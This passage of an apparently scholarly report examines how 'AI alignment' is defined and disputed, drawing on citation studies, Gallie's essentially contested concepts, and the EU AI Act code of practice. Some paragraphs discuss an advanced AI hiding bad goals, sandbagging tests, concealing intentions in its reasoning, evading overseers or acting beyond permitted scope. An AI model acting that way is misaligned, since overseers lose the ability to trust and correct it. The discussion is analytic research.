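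When the labels are shuffled at random, the figure is still 86.4%, only 1.7 percentage points lower than with the real labels. The difference is statistically significant but small. In almost any network with a few very prolific members, most short routes run through those members, so two random halves of the same authors would depend on them nearly as much as safety and ethics do.

Roytburg and Miller also tested how quickly the bridges disappeared when they removed the best-connected authors. They concluded that the real network decays much faster than the scrambled ones, but their table does not support this for the top 5%. After 200 removals, the share of chains through this group had fallen by 37 points in the real network, 39 points with shuffled labels and 59 points with rewired links.

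Their distance measurements suggest a mild separation. They calculated the share of pairs of researchers connected by at most five co-authorship links. For a safety author and an ethics author, the share is 16.9%, compared with 21.5% when the labels are shuffled. For two ethics authors it is only 15.0%, so an ethics researcher is slightly more likely to be within five links of a given safety researcher than of a given ethics colleague. At seven links, the difference between pairs within a camp and pairs across the camps is no longer statistically significant.

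The study gives fair evidence that people tend to publish with others who use similar terms, and weaker evidence that they form two isolated communities. It gives no evidence of what either community means by "alignment".

### Who refers to whom

Roytburg and Miller studied co-authorship and included no citation data. They chose co-authorship because it shows people actively working together, whereas a citation may be a courtesy, a criticism or a habit. Jha and colleagues mistakenly say the study found "citation homophily", and this report repeated their mistake when it said earlier that papers mostly cite their own side. The correction doesn't weaken Jha and colleagues' objection to the study, and perhaps strengthens it, because a list of co-authors is even weaker evidence of whether two ideals conflict than a list of references.

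*Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) is the closest thing to a citation study. It covers 1,775 ethics papers, the complete output of the AIES and FAccT conferences up to July 2025. Safety has no equivalent conference, so the 1,780 safety papers come from an existing collection and the websites of 35 laboratories and individual researchers. Selecting papers by source avoids sorting them by keyword, but it assumes that every FAccT paper is about ethics.

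A language model, GPT-6 Luna, then read each paper, in full where possible, and recorded whether it refers to the other field. It found no such reference in 75% of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers. It also gave every paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously the paper engages with the other field's positions and one for how far it combines the two fields' concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh class 95.4% of the papers as disengaged, meaning they score low on both.

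They checked the model's scores on 272 papers by reading the papers and scoring them too. At first their agreement with the model was modest, with a kappa of 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. Where the scores differed, they read the model's reasons and changed their own score if the reasons convinced them, which raised the figures to 0.68 and 0.62. The higher figures therefore partly measure how persuasive those reasons were. They report no separate check of the yes-or-no question behind the 75% and the 60%, and that question can be hard to answer. For example, it isn't obvious whether an ethics paper that cites InstructGPT for its training method has referred to AI safety.

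It is also unclear what percentage to expect. A paper on facial recognition at airports has no particular reason to mention scheming AI, even if its authors have read about it. The 25% and 40% of papers that do mention the other field seem like a lot for two supposedly separate fields, though most of these mentions are brief.

Among the few papers that engage closely with both fields, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found 59 that try to connect them and 32 that attack the other side's approach. About 31% of each group deals with moral reasoning. Learning a reward from people is a topic in 25% of the connecting papers and 38% of the hostile ones. Each topic appears in roughly 10% of the papers that don't engage with the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh conclude that the fields meet most directly on value alignment, which they call an "overloaded" notion. The connecting papers are typically about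 whose values a safety technique should serve. One doubt raised in the hostile papers is whether anyone can combine many people's conflicting values into a single target.

The two fields argue about the target and the principal in published replies to each other. This is some evidence that they share a concept of alignment but dispute the details, though the numbers are small and a language model did much of the sorting.

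### A field full of newcomers

Any map of this literature goes out of date quickly. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found that research had already increased markedly since 2015, and they identified value alignment as the most important long-term topic.

A more recent count covers all 55,794 papers that three large machine-learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, accepted from 2019 to 2026. A language model classified each paper, based on its title and abstract, as AI safety, truthfulness and reliability, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of papers in 2019 (9 of 2,701) to 8.3% in 2026 (999 of 11,979, with NeurIPS still to come). Most of the growth came after 2023.

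The exact percentages depend on how the classes are defined. A paper about both safety and fairness can be counted in only one class, and the people who made the count accept that the borders are fuzzy. The model also applied the same present-day description of safety to every year, so it may have missed some 2019 papers that described similar work in other terms. These errors could not plausibly explain the whole increase from nine papers to 999.

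The same project checked papers for links to known safety organisations and funders. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had such a link. In 2026, 150 of the 954 papers whose full text was available did, or 16%. Even if the search missed some links, most people who now publish on AI safety at these conferences seem to come from outside the institutions where the word "alignment" began. They may have learned the word from a textbook, the InstructGPT paper or each other, so a map of the older community would not show which meaning they picked up.

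The field was already varied before most of them arrived. In *Researching Alignment Research* (2022), Jan Kirchner and colleagues used software to sort alignment research into five groups:

- agent alignment, about systems that act in an environment
- tool alignment, about systems such as language models that turn an input into an output
- value alignment, about learning what people prefer
- alignment foundations, about the basic concepts
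- AI governance

The software formed these groups from the wording of titles and abstracts, not from who cited whom, so they reflect topics. Two researchers could share a definition and still land in different groups because one works on robots and the other on chatbots. The group names are still informative, because "value alignment" is one part of the field here but the whole problem in Russell and Norvig's textbook, published two years earlier.

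### A study that would settle the matter

A search of preprints found no study that maps citations among papers on alignment, and none that records which source authors cite when they define it. Such studies may exist elsewhere, and similar ones exist for other subjects. *A Computational Analysis and Visualization of In-Text Reference Networks Across Philosophical Texts* (2025) mentions work that used citations to measure the isolation of groups of philosophical texts. *Twenty-Four Years of Empirical Research on Trust in AI* (2023) mapped which works researchers cite together on trust in AI, a concept with much the same problems as alignment. The most central works included Mayer et al. (1995) and Lee and See (2004).

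That example also shows why an ordinary citation map can't establish which definition researchers have adopted. Mayer and colleagues define trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone, while Lee and See define it as an attitude. Researchers constantly cite the two articles together, so a map places them side by side. To find out which definition a paper adopts, someone has to read the sentence containing the citation.

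A study of alignment could start with every paper from a fixed list of conferences and journals that applies the word "alignment" or "aligned" to an AI system, whether the paper is about safety, ethics or neither. For each paper, coders would find the sentence that defines the term, if there is one, and record the object, the target, the principal and any source cited there. A language model could do much of this work. *The backbone of science* (2026) describes a suitable technique, in which the model is given a whole article and a description of a category, and lists the references that fit the category. Here the category would be "sources for the definition of alignment". People would first have to code a few hundred papers independently, because it can be hard to tell even whether a paper contains a definition. When two readers in a study by Smart and colleagues judged whether papers defined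 "values", they agreed little more often than expected by chance.

The coders would have to take the references from the papers themselves, because citation databases mostly cover journals and conferences, and several of the founding definitions appeared on websites.

Any two papers in the collection could then be compared in two ways, by the source they cite and by the details they give.

| | Same details | Different details |
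|---|---|---|
| **Same source cited** | The authors may have copied one definition | The definition has drifted, as when Ji and colleagues credited "intentions and values" to a paper about intentions |
| **Different sources cited** | The authors probably agree independently | The authors probably have separate meanings |

Counting matching definitions alone can't distinguish the two boxes on the left, and mapping citations alone can't distinguish the two boxes in each row.

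The next step would be to test whether separate groups keep separate meanings. Grouping papers by vocabulary would build in the result, so the groups should come from the co-authorship or citation network. Suppose the network splits 100 papers into two groups of 50. In one group, 40 papers name intentions as the target and 10 name values, and in the other the numbers are reversed. By the pair count used earlier for the founding definitions, agreement within each group is (40×39 + 10×9) / (50×49), or 67%, and agreement between the groups is (40×10 + 10×40) / (50×50), or 32%. A gap of that size would support the idea that isolation preserves separate meanings. If both groups were divided evenly between intentions and values, the two figures would be 49% and 50%. Papers would then disagree about as often within a group as between groups, however isolated the groups were.

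If a consensus is emerging, agreement between the groups should rise from year to year, even among pairs of papers that cite different sources. If it rises only among papers that cite the same survey, those papers are just repeating the survey's definition.

A pilot study of the 281 papers that Dönmez and Falenska listed would show little about disagreements over what is being aligned, since nearly all of the papers concern language models. Any version of the study would also have to exclude papers that don't define alignment.

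## Whether alignment is an essentially contested concept

Such a study could show whether definitions of alignment are converging. But people may never stop disagreeing about some concepts, even after more argument and with more knowledge. If alignment is one of them, researchers won't agree on the details.

The idea comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), which discusses the endless arguments over what counts as art, democracy or a Christian life. Gallie thought that some of these arguments are genuine disputes, in which each side has respectable arguments and evidence but no argument can settle the matter. He called the concepts at the centre of these disputes essentially contested. He accepted that other such arguments result from confusion or a clash of interests, which is how people often explain them.

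### Gallie's seven conditions

Gallie explains the idea with an imaginary championship that has no judges, points or end of season. The game is something like skittles, and the champions are whichever team plays it best. Each team concentrates on a different aspect of bowling, such as speed, direction, height, swerve or spin, though nobody can bowl with speed alone. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" and try to win over the undecided. They disagree about which team is best because they disagree about what makes a team good. A fine display of fast bowling can still give a wavering supporter of another team a good reason to switch, and it may impress those who don't.

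He then lists seven conditions, which he also applies to democracy.

| Condition | What it requires | Democracy, according to Gallie |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Appraisal | The word credits something with a valued achievement | To call a decision democratic is usually to approve of it |
| 2. Complexity | The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole | It includes elections, equal access to office and active participation |
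| 3. Rival descriptions | People can reasonably rank the parts in different orders | Some put the power to remove governments first, others equality or self-government |
| 4. Openness | The achievement can change with circumstances in ways nobody can predict | People raise or lower their democratic targets as circumstances alter |
| 5. Aggressive and defensive use | Each side knows that others dispute its use, and has some grasp of their criteria | Rival groups claim the word against each other |
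| 6. An exemplar | All sides derive their use from an original whose authority they accept | They look back to a long tradition of revolts and reforms against inequality, such as the French Revolution |
| 7. Useful rivalry | Competition between the uses plausibly develops the original achievement as well as possible | Gallie leaves this open, since the rivalry may instead inflame conflicts |

The first five conditions define an essentially contested concept. Gallie added the other two to answer the objection that the fast bowlers and the straight bowlers may be playing different games, and think they are rivals only because they are confused about the word "champions". He replies that they are playing the same game if each style developed by imitating and adapting the play of one original team, or a tradition of teams, that they all accept as the model.

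No scholar seems to have claimed that alignment is essentially contested in Gallie's sense, so the idea is only a hypothesis. The closest claim is about artificial general intelligence (AGI). *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that "intelligence" has several of the properties Gallie listed, but doesn't decide whether the rival parties recognise a shared exemplar.

### Alignment against the conditions

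Alignment meets the first condition in most ordinary uses, because a company that calls its model "aligned", without saying with what, is recommending it. But calling a machine aligned with a particular group or goal is not necessarily praise. Russell also wrote of machines aligned with a "nefarious subgroup", and Soares's later definition allows any goal at all.

Alignment also has several parts, which people can rank differently. Most people want an assistant to be honest and useful and to respect limits, but OpenAI found with GPT-6.1 Astra that staying within scope traded off against avoiding laziness. One engineer might prefer an assistant that often stops to ask permission, another might prefer one that finishes the work, and each could reasonably call their choice better aligned.

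The dispute between intent and outcome alignment fits the third condition less well. In Gallie's game, every team has to give at least some weight to speed, direction and the other qualities. Christiano's definition gives no weight to results, since an assistant that means well but buys the wrong fruit is still fully aligned. The two sides are therefore arguably not ranking the same qualities in a different order.

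Openness is easier to establish. In 2014 MIRI used "aligned" for machines more intelligent than any person, but by 2026 a model could count as misaligned for using an outside tool without permission. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* argues that current models cannot reach a fully aligned end state because they are probabilistic and general-purpose, so nobody can list all their uses and outputs. This shows that the list of cases is open, but Gallie also meant that new circumstances can change the standard of success, as when a team bowls fast on a difficult alley and shows people what speed can do. The new attention to scope, now that models can act without supervision, looks like such a change.

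The evidence on the fifth condition is mixed. Many authors never define alignment, so they aren't defending a definition against anyone. But some researchers do dispute what the word means. In *The Problem With the Word 'Alignment'*, an essay for the AI Objectives Institute, Grietzer (2024) writes that many mainstream AI researchers regard making systems better at their tasks as alignment work, while people worried about an AI takeover dismiss it as ordinary product improvement with a safety label. A commenter on the essay insisted that a tool without goals can't be aligned with anyone, any more than an axe is aligned with the person swinging it. The commenter knew the rival use well and rejected it, as Gallie's condition requires.

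An exemplar is much harder to find, because no AI system seems to have the standing of an original that all sides accept as aligned. Researchers do share examples of failure, such as King Midas and the boat that circled for points, but a failure isn't an achievement to imitate. In Gallie's account, democracy's exemplar is largely a history of opposition to inequality, so perhaps a tradition of avoiding Midas's mistake could serve as an exemplar for alignment. But researchers who came to the subject from work on biased hiring software have a different history, and Gallie allows for separate traditions only if they are similar enough.

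Good human conduct is another candidate. Grietzer points out that people manage to be respectful and helpful to their friends without fully knowing what those friends care about. Supporters of most definitions could admire a considerate friend for different reasons, such as her good intentions or the help she gives. But none of the founding definitions refers to such a model, and someone worried about superintelligence may doubt that a friend is a useful guide to it.

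The seventh condition is that rivalry develops the exemplar's achievement, and without an exemplar it isn't clear how to apply it. Competition between definitions has probably helped in a looser sense. For example, Gabriel's criticism of intentions drew attention to harmful requests. But McKinlay and colleagues found that researchers struggle to use each other's tests partly because they are unsure what value alignment is. Gallie also warned that rivalry over a concept can frustrate the activity it is supposed to improve. He hoped that people who recognised a concept as essentially contested would treat their opponents as a permanent source of useful criticism, but he admitted that they might instead give up on persuasion.

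On Gallie's account, a concept that meets the first five conditions but fails the last two may just be confused. Disagreement about alignment may therefore have less flattering explanations than essential contestedness.

### An empty signifier

*The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares alignment to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a word with no fixed meaning that can unite very different people behind it. In an election, for example, a pensioner and a student can both vote for "change" while hoping for opposite things. Laclau distinguished an empty signifier from a floating signifier, whose meaning shifts with context. An empty signifier has more to do with power, because groups compete to give it their own meaning, and this competition helps maintain the existing order.

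Kirk and colleagues argue that alignment is a fairly unobjectionable goal in principle but has no shared definition that people can put into practice. Developers can't leave the term vague when they train a language model, because they have to collect data and tell the people who label it what to look for. In one project that Kirk and colleagues discuss, the researchers wanted summaries of good "quality" and wrote guidelines asking labellers to prefer the present tense. The word "quality" doesn't imply that rule, so somebody had to choose it. Developers also have to make larger choices of this kind, such as whose values a model should follow.

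This diagnosis fits the gloss about "human intentions and values" well, and it would explain why so many papers about alignment leave their aims unclear. It fits the more detailed definitions badly. Christiano deliberately narrowed the term, which made it less appealing because his definition leaves out several things that people want from AI.

The claim about power also needs more evidence. Kirk and colleagues draw an analogy with Laclau's theory, but they don't investigate who gains from the vagueness. The companies in BlueDot's list mentioned human values more often than the individual researchers did, but ten definitions are too few to show that anyone gains from vague wording.

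### Three concepts and their conflicts

Jha and colleagues instead think that the term "AI alignment" is polysemous, and describe three ideals that researchers have in mind when they use it.

| Ideal | When a system is misaligned | Object | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task Reliability | Its outputs fall short of the most competent ones possible in at least one respect | Behaviour that people can measure locally | The developer's intentions |
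| Social Judiciousness | Its outputs, where people actually use it, create, continue or worsen undesirable social trends | Deployed systems in realistic settings | Some outside moral or social standard |
| Takeover Avoidance | It optimises for undesirable effects in the real world | What a highly advanced AI is optimising for | Goals that don't lead to a takeover |

Takeover Avoidance differs from the other two because good behaviour is weak evidence for it. An advanced AI with goals that people would reject has a reason to hide those goals until nobody can interfere. So it might perform every task well and do no social harm for years.

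Jha and colleagues argue that these ideals can conflict because they respond to different dangers. Some harms come from incompetence, as when a system trained on unrepresentative photographs fails to recognise darker-skinned faces. Others come from competence put to bad use, as in a takeover. Making a system more competent reduces the danger from incompetence but may increase the danger from misuse of its competence.

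Their main example is hallucination, the tendency of language models to make things up. Reducing it counts as progress under Social Judiciousness. But a model with a better grasp of facts may also know more about its own circumstances, including when someone is testing it. If the model has bad goals, it could use that knowledge to evade its overseers or deliberately do badly on tests to hide its abilities (sandbagging). Someone concerned with takeover might therefore object to reducing hallucinations unless developers add other safeguards.

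Other goals conflict too. Training a model to produce only inoffensive reasoning makes it more pleasant to use, but may also teach it to conceal its intentions. Better performance on one task can come with more errors elsewhere. Jha and colleagues give an example of what can happen when developers train for higher scores in mathematics. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, hallucinated more than GPT-4.5 on one of the company's tests.

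The hallucination example is plausible, but Jha and colleagues don't measure the effect. They leave for future research how often reducing hallucination also increases abilities that a scheming model could use. The answer may depend on what "hallucination" means. Olteanu, Blodgett and colleagues (2025) note in *Rigor in AI* that researchers use the word for nonsense, for factual errors, and for content missing from the input or the training data. A chatbot that learns to answer "I don't know" makes fewer factual errors without learning any new facts, and it is less obvious why this would help it scheme.

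Jha and colleagues also respond to the objection that a single concept covers all three ideals. They argue that no single ideal can unify goals that conflict in practice. Another objection is that people who prefer different ideals simply have different values. Jha and colleagues reply that almost nobody wants an AI takeover, so researchers who give low priority to preventing one must think it unlikely, which is a disagreement about facts.

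The second point is convincing, but the first goes too far. A drug may help the heart and damage the kidneys without making heart and kidney health incompatible or giving "health" two meanings. One patient can have both, just as one AI could be reliable, socially harmless and free of any tendency to take over. The ideals do exclude each other when a developer wants something harmful, such as a recommender that gets clicks by keeping people awake, but even that doesn't show they have nothing in common. Gallie would expect people to want several things under one name and to disagree about which to sacrifice.

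The other objection is that the ideals rarely conflict in practice. Jha and colleagues concede that some measures, such as filtering a model's training data and letting outsiders evaluate the model, serve more than one ideal. They reply that even outside evaluation can go wrong, because an auditor might test whether a model can copy itself when the real concern was demographic bias. They also report finding no published argument that the ideals are broadly complementary. The auditor example shows that an ambiguous word can lead to the wrong test, but not that progress on one ideal sets back another, because an auditor with enough time could run both tests.

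Some of the ambiguity may be harmless. Grietzer's essay, which builds on internal writings by Jha, lists six problems that people call "the Alignment Problem", including avoiding takeover, understanding how an AI reasons and protecting human agency. A reader replied that a broad label is useful and compared it to "ethics", which covers both the theory of value and practical rules for allocating donated organs. Specialists in these two subjects can both work on ethics without contradicting each other, and two people can likewise both work on alignment while meaning different things by "aligned".

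Grietzer worries that talk of a single Alignment Problem suggests that solving one of the six would solve the others. On the view Grietzer calls the Berkeley Model, giving an AI the right human values is effectively both necessary to prevent a takeover and sufficient to secure a good future. This is a claim about how AI works and how it affects society, and people who build it into a definition may never check whether it is true.

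### Contested constructs and a young field

Olteanu and colleagues describe "value alignment" as a contested construct, meaning an abstract property that researchers try to study or measure but define in competing or conflicting ways. Their other examples are "hallucination", "AGI" and "human-likeness". They recommend that researchers choose an explicit meaning for the work at hand, because progress is otherwise hard to assess.

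This diagnosis is almost certainly correct, but it is a much weaker claim than Gallie's. It requires only that definitions conflict now, not that they always will, and it doesn't explain why they conflict. Olteanu and colleagues mention value alignment in a list and offer no separate evidence about it.

The definitions of alignment may conflict simply because the field is young, since researchers often settle on clearer terms as they learn more. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* rejects this explanation for AGI, arguing that if a system counts as AGI by one measure but not another, the term is contested and not merely immature.

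But immature terms can also produce conflicting answers. In *Moby-Dick*, Ishmael insists that the whale is a fish, although he knows Linnaeus listed how it differs from other fish. Chalmers uses this passage in *Verbal Disputes* to show that two people can agree on the facts about an animal and disagree about what to call it. Biologists stopped calling whales fish long ago, so a dispute with conflicting answers can still end.

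Gallie would reply that "fish" isn't a term of praise. He also thought that scientists can settle disputes between rival theories because they accept general methods for choosing between them, and that people who argue about democracy have no such methods. This suggests that the field's youth might explain the factual parts of the dispute over alignment better than the moral ones. Researchers might learn enough about how language models work internally to agree on what it means for one to be "trying" to do something. They are less likely to find an experiment that settles whether a video site should serve its owner or its visitors.

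Alignment could be an essentially contested concept even though researchers have used the term in this sense for only about twelve years. Gallie noted that art was also fairly new as a theoretical concept, and he thought that people had contested it throughout its history.

### What remains when nobody may say "aligned"

Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about the meaning of a word. In an example he takes from William James, a man walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk moves to keep the tree between them, and his companions argue about whether he has gone round the squirrel. He has if "going round" means passing to the squirrel's north, east, south and west, but not if it means passing in front of it, to its right, behind it and to its left, because the squirrel always faced him. Once his companions distinguish these two meanings,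 they have nothing left to argue about.

One way to test whether a dispute is verbal is to ban the disputed word and see whether people still disagree. In the earlier example, an assistant mistakenly buys apples for a woman who prefers oranges. Someone who defines alignment by intent calls the assistant aligned, while someone who defines it by outcome may call it misaligned. Without the word, both can agree that the assistant was trying to do what she wanted and that she got the wrong fruit, so their dispute about this assistant was verbal.

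The two camps would still have other disagreements under the ban. They might disagree about whether an AI that tries to do what people want is likely to produce good results, since a well-meaning AI could misunderstand people or gradually change what they value. They might also disagree about which problem researchers should solve first. Agreeing on a definition of "aligned" wouldn't settle these questions of fact and priority.

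Banning the word "alignment" barely affects disputes about whose values should count. Suppose a university uses an AI to award scholarships, and everyone agrees that it should match society's values. One official wants the money to go to the students with the best marks, and another wants it to go to those who couldn't otherwise afford to study. They will disagree just as much if nobody mentions alignment. In discussing social justice, Gallie describes a similar conflict between rewarding merit and giving everyone who cooperates the means to a worthwhile life.

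Some disputes about the alignment target are partly factual. IEAI (2026), a brief from the Institute for Ethics in Artificial Intelligence at the Technical University of Munich, questions the common assumption that a system that follows people's preferences will also follow their values. Even without using the word "aligned", researchers could ask whether people who click on one video after another later think they spent the evening well. They could investigate this by asking those people, but they would still need to decide how much weight to give the answers.

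The test has limits. *Verbal Disputes and the Varieties of Verbalness* (Vermeulen, 2018) argues that accounts like Chalmers's miss some kinds of verbal dispute in philosophy. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* argues that anyone who calls a careful philosophical debate merely verbal has a heavy burden of proof. Imaginary disputants may also give up more easily than real ones. Nobody seems to have tried the test on researchers who disagree about alignment.

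A verbal dispute can also matter a great deal. Chalmers notes that a legal case may depend on what counts as murder, and that calling an act "torture" changes how people see it. If a company promises a customer an "aligned" assistant, the meaning of the word may determine who pays for any damage the assistant causes. The word's positive connotation gives people another reason to argue over its meaning.

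### Is only the target contested?

Someone might accept all this and still deny that alignment is essentially contested. They could argue that alignment simply means one thing matching another, and that people disagree only about what an AI should match. Bristow and colleagues come close to this view when they define alignment as the degree to which an AI system does what we want, and add that the definition of "what we want" is contested.

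The word "tall" seems to work this way. Chalmers imagines one person calling the basketball player Michael Jordan tall by the standards of academics, and another denying that he is tall by the standards of basketball players. They understand tallness equally well, and can end their dispute by saying which standard they mean. Similarly, two people might agree that the video recommender is aligned with its owner's wishes and misaligned with its visitors' interests.

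This reply is right about phrases that specify a target, but people often use "aligned" without one, as a term of praise. Nobody minds adding "for a basketball player" to "tall", but if the owner adds "with my wishes" to "aligned", a visitor may answer that the owner's wishes are the wrong thing to match. The visitor is then disputing what deserves the praise.

Researchers also disagree about more than the target. Jha and colleagues stress that researchers often disagree about what they are trying to align, such as a model's measurable behaviour, its hidden goals or the whole system of people and software around it. People can also disagree about what counts as a match. Two companies may both want a model to follow its user's intent, but one may forgive an unauthorised step more readily than an unfinished task. Shen and colleagues' concept of bidirectional alignment raises the question of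 whether people should also adapt to AI.

Many of these disagreements disappear once people specify the object and the standard of success, but the disagreement over whose values should count remains. If alignment is essentially contested, that is probably because it depends on ideas such as justice and a good life, which people argued about long before AI existed. If people with different moral beliefs came to accept the fair principles that Gabriel hopes to find, and kept accepting them, that would be good evidence that even this dispute can end. Gallie's account suggests that they would go on arguing about what is fair.

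### Evidence that would favour each diagnosis

The explanations can all be true, because the same word can be vague in a press release, ambiguous between two research papers and disputed for good reasons in a debate about values. But they lead to different expectations about what researchers will do.

| Diagnosis | What would support it | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Essentially contested | Researchers who know the facts and the rival definitions still insist on their own, while accepting a common exemplar | They give up the word readily, or have no exemplar in common |
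| Empty signifier | People agree on the word until they have to write instructions for labellers, and those who control the instructions gain influence | Authors of vague papers turn out to have precise and similar definitions in mind |
| Polysemous | Arguments stop when each sense has its own name | People who understand the separate names still claim "alignment" for one sense |
| Immature | Definitions and verdicts converge over many years, even among authors who rely on different sources | Disagreement continues after researchers have settled the relevant facts |

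The table omits Olteanu and colleagues' diagnosis because that diagnosis requires only conflicting definitions, which already exist. Jha and colleagues also claim that the three ideals compete in practice. Experiments would support this claim if they showed that models regularly became better at scheming when their hallucinations were reduced. If only some methods of reducing hallucination had this effect, developers could avoid much of the conflict by choosing others.

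Surveys could test the explanations in the table. Researchers could judge whether the video recommender is aligned, learn how their opponents define alignment, and then judge the recommender again using separate terms for intentions, outcomes and the interests of visitors. If nearly all the disagreement disappeared, polysemy would be the best explanation. Gallie's explanation would look better if they still argued about which of the three deserved to be called alignment and could recognise some force in each other's reasons.

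The survey would have to record how researchers classify cases as well as how they define alignment, because people don't always apply a word as they define it. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) distinguishes the manifest concept, which people think they are using, from the operative concept, which guides how they classify cases. It presents evidence that the two differ among AI safety researchers, who often speak and act in ways that conflict with their professed idea of safety. If the same is true of alignment, a researcher who defines it by outcomes may still count a well-meaning assistant that buys the wrong fruit as aligned. Researchers with rival definitions might then agree about more cases than their papers suggest, and those who share a definition might agree about fewer.

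## What a single definition would gain and cost

A government or a standards body could pick one definition of alignment and ask everyone to use it, even if researchers never agree on one. Whether this would help depends on what people need the definition for.

### Comparing and combining studies

A shared definition would let researchers compare and pool their results. Suppose ten teams each try the same training method on 100 requests, and the model does the right thing about half the time. Each team's figure then has a standard error of 5 percentage points, which is roughly how far off it is likely to be by chance. If all ten teams mean the same thing by "the right thing", a reviewer can pool the 1,000 requests and cut the standard error to about 1.6 points. If the teams use five different meanings, two teams to each, the reviewer can pool only 200 requests per meaning, and the standard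 error is about 3.5 points.

The teams would have to share a test as well as a definition to get this benefit, because a reviewer couldn't pool figures from teams that used different tests for the same definition.

Some experts think clearer terms would help people work together. In *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) recommend a standard taxonomy, an agreed set of terms and the relations between them, for AI security. This field includes protecting AI systems from theft and attack and containing AI agents that might turn malicious. Alignment is one of several neighbouring terms they want to clarify, because it can mean alignment with a specific user or with the values of society. They worry that without a common language, funders, researchers and policymakers will work in isolation. They don't estimate how much harm the present confusion does.

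The taxonomy came ninth on their list of the most cost-effective priorities. At a workshop, 14 experts from industry, government and civil society rated the importance of each candidate project from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated the effort each would take, and researchers counted the existing efforts. Gekker and colleagues converted the five importance ratings to −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100, and then calculated

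cost-effectiveness = average importance / (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The taxonomy's score of 0.51 was the tenth-highest, counting a higher-scoring project on audits that the list omits and that already appeared among the most important priorities. Its average importance was only 15.20, compared with 46.89 for the top project, a national strategy to deter the theft and sabotage of AI. These experts seem to have considered clearer terms useful and fairly easy to achieve, but not urgent.

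Even this modest ranking depends on one expert's rating. Participants could skip projects, and the published average and standard deviation (28.62) fit only one set of ratings from ten experts: one 5, five 4s, two 3s and two 2s. After conversion these add up to 152 (100 + 50 + 2 + 0), so the single 5 accounts for about two thirds of the total. If that expert had chosen 4, the average importance would have been 6.2, the cost-effectiveness about 0.21, and the taxonomy would have dropped out of the top ten. Gekker and colleagues acknowledge that their conversion may amplify extreme ratings.

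They also don't ask for one definition of each term. They suggest a glossary that records which terms have several definitions, workshops that write down disagreements as well as agreements, and large surveys of how people use the terms. They warn that standardising too early can suppress useful differences in approach.

### What an auditor could do with "human intent"

Auditors need a definition more than most researchers do, because they have to decide whether a system passes. The EU's AI Act gives them a phrase to start from. According to the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, international approaches have identified a need to watch for "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". The page also lists chemical weapons, cyberattacks and models that copy themselves among the risks from general-purpose AI models. But the phrase is in a recital, which explains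 the purpose of a law and doesn't create duties by itself.

The recital refers to human intent but doesn't specify whose. The assistant that helped a man defraud his elderly neighbour would pass if "human" meant the user, and fail if it meant a company that forbids fraud. The recital also contains no test or threshold. Under another recital, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114*, providers of the riskiest general-purpose models should evaluate them, particularly before first putting them on the market. It mentions adversarial testing, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, but an auditor still has to find out what counts as a failure.

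A code of practice, published in July 2025, gives more detail. Companies can follow the code or show compliance with the Act another way, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains. The Commission was due to start enforcing the rules on 2 August 2026. The code's safety and security chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), lists "misalignment with human intent" and "misalignment with human values" as two separate tendencies a model may have. Its example of the second is disregard for fundamental rights. The glossary defines "deception", "near miss" and even "appropriate", but neither alignment nor misalignment. The chapter also lists unreliability as a separate tendency, whereas Ji and colleagues treat robustness as one objective of alignment.

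Other parts of the code are easier to test. For example, it describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. An auditor would not need a definition of alignment to interrupt a model during 500 tasks and count how often it stops.

The code also asks each company to specify how it intends its model to operate. In the wording reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Behavior Specification Transparency* (2025), the specification covers the model's principles, how it should prioritise them, the topics on which it should refuse instructions, and the system prompt (instructions the model receives before a conversation begins). If a company's specification rules out help with fraud, an auditor can send the model a few hundred fraudulent requests and count how many it fulfils, taking "human intent" to mean what the developer has written down.

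This makes an audit possible, but it also lets each company choose what the audit tests. If a company's specification doesn't require its model to stay within scope, the model can't fail the audit for going beyond it. If one model obeys 98% of a long list of rules and another obeys 99% of a short list, a buyer can't tell from those figures which model is safer. To solve this problem, someone would have to write a single list that regulators could give every company.

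### What a fixed definition could shut out

Whoever writes an official definition gains power over the people who have to use it. If a law defined alignment as doing what the developer intends, the owner of the click-maximising video site could advertise the recommender as officially aligned. Visitors could still complain that it kept them awake, but they could no longer call it misaligned under the law. A definition based on visitors' long-term interests would favour the visitors instead, and might force the owner to redesign the site.

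A fixed definition can also exclude research problems. If a charity reserved its alignment grants for projects that fit Christiano's definition, a project on whether a well-meaning AI might gradually change its users' values wouldn't qualify, nor would one on sealing off a dangerous AI from the outside world. Christiano didn't narrow the word to deny money to other problems.

Definitions also go out of date. If a standards body had adopted InstructGPT's sense of alignment in 2022, its test would probably have examined a model's answers. A model that gave excellent answers but used outside tools without permission might then have passed.

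Drafters can avoid some of these objections by making a definition very broad. Hardly anyone objects to "alignment with human intent", but it gives engineers very little guidance on what to build.

Rob Bensinger, who recalled how MIRI and Russell came to mean different things by "alignment", has basically given up on getting everyone to use the word the same way. He thinks the best anyone can do now is specify "intent alignment" or "outcome alignment" when the difference matters.

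He wants to keep both concepts. If outcome alignment had no name, he would want someone to invent one. A precise technical definition is at best a loose proxy for the results people want, and he fears that researchers who concentrate on the proxy may forget the results.

One person who argued with Bensinger thought "aligned" was a natural word for an AI that really has good intentions. On the outcome definition, an AI might count as aligned even if it wanted to kill everyone, provided its makers had ensured that it couldn't get away with it. Bensinger replied that "well-intentioned" and "benevolent" are clearer words for good motives, and that people call two countries aligned without supposing that either cares about the other as much as about itself. They didn't agree on what "aligned" should mean, but they could both describe such an AI without misunderstanding each other.

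### Cooperating without agreeing

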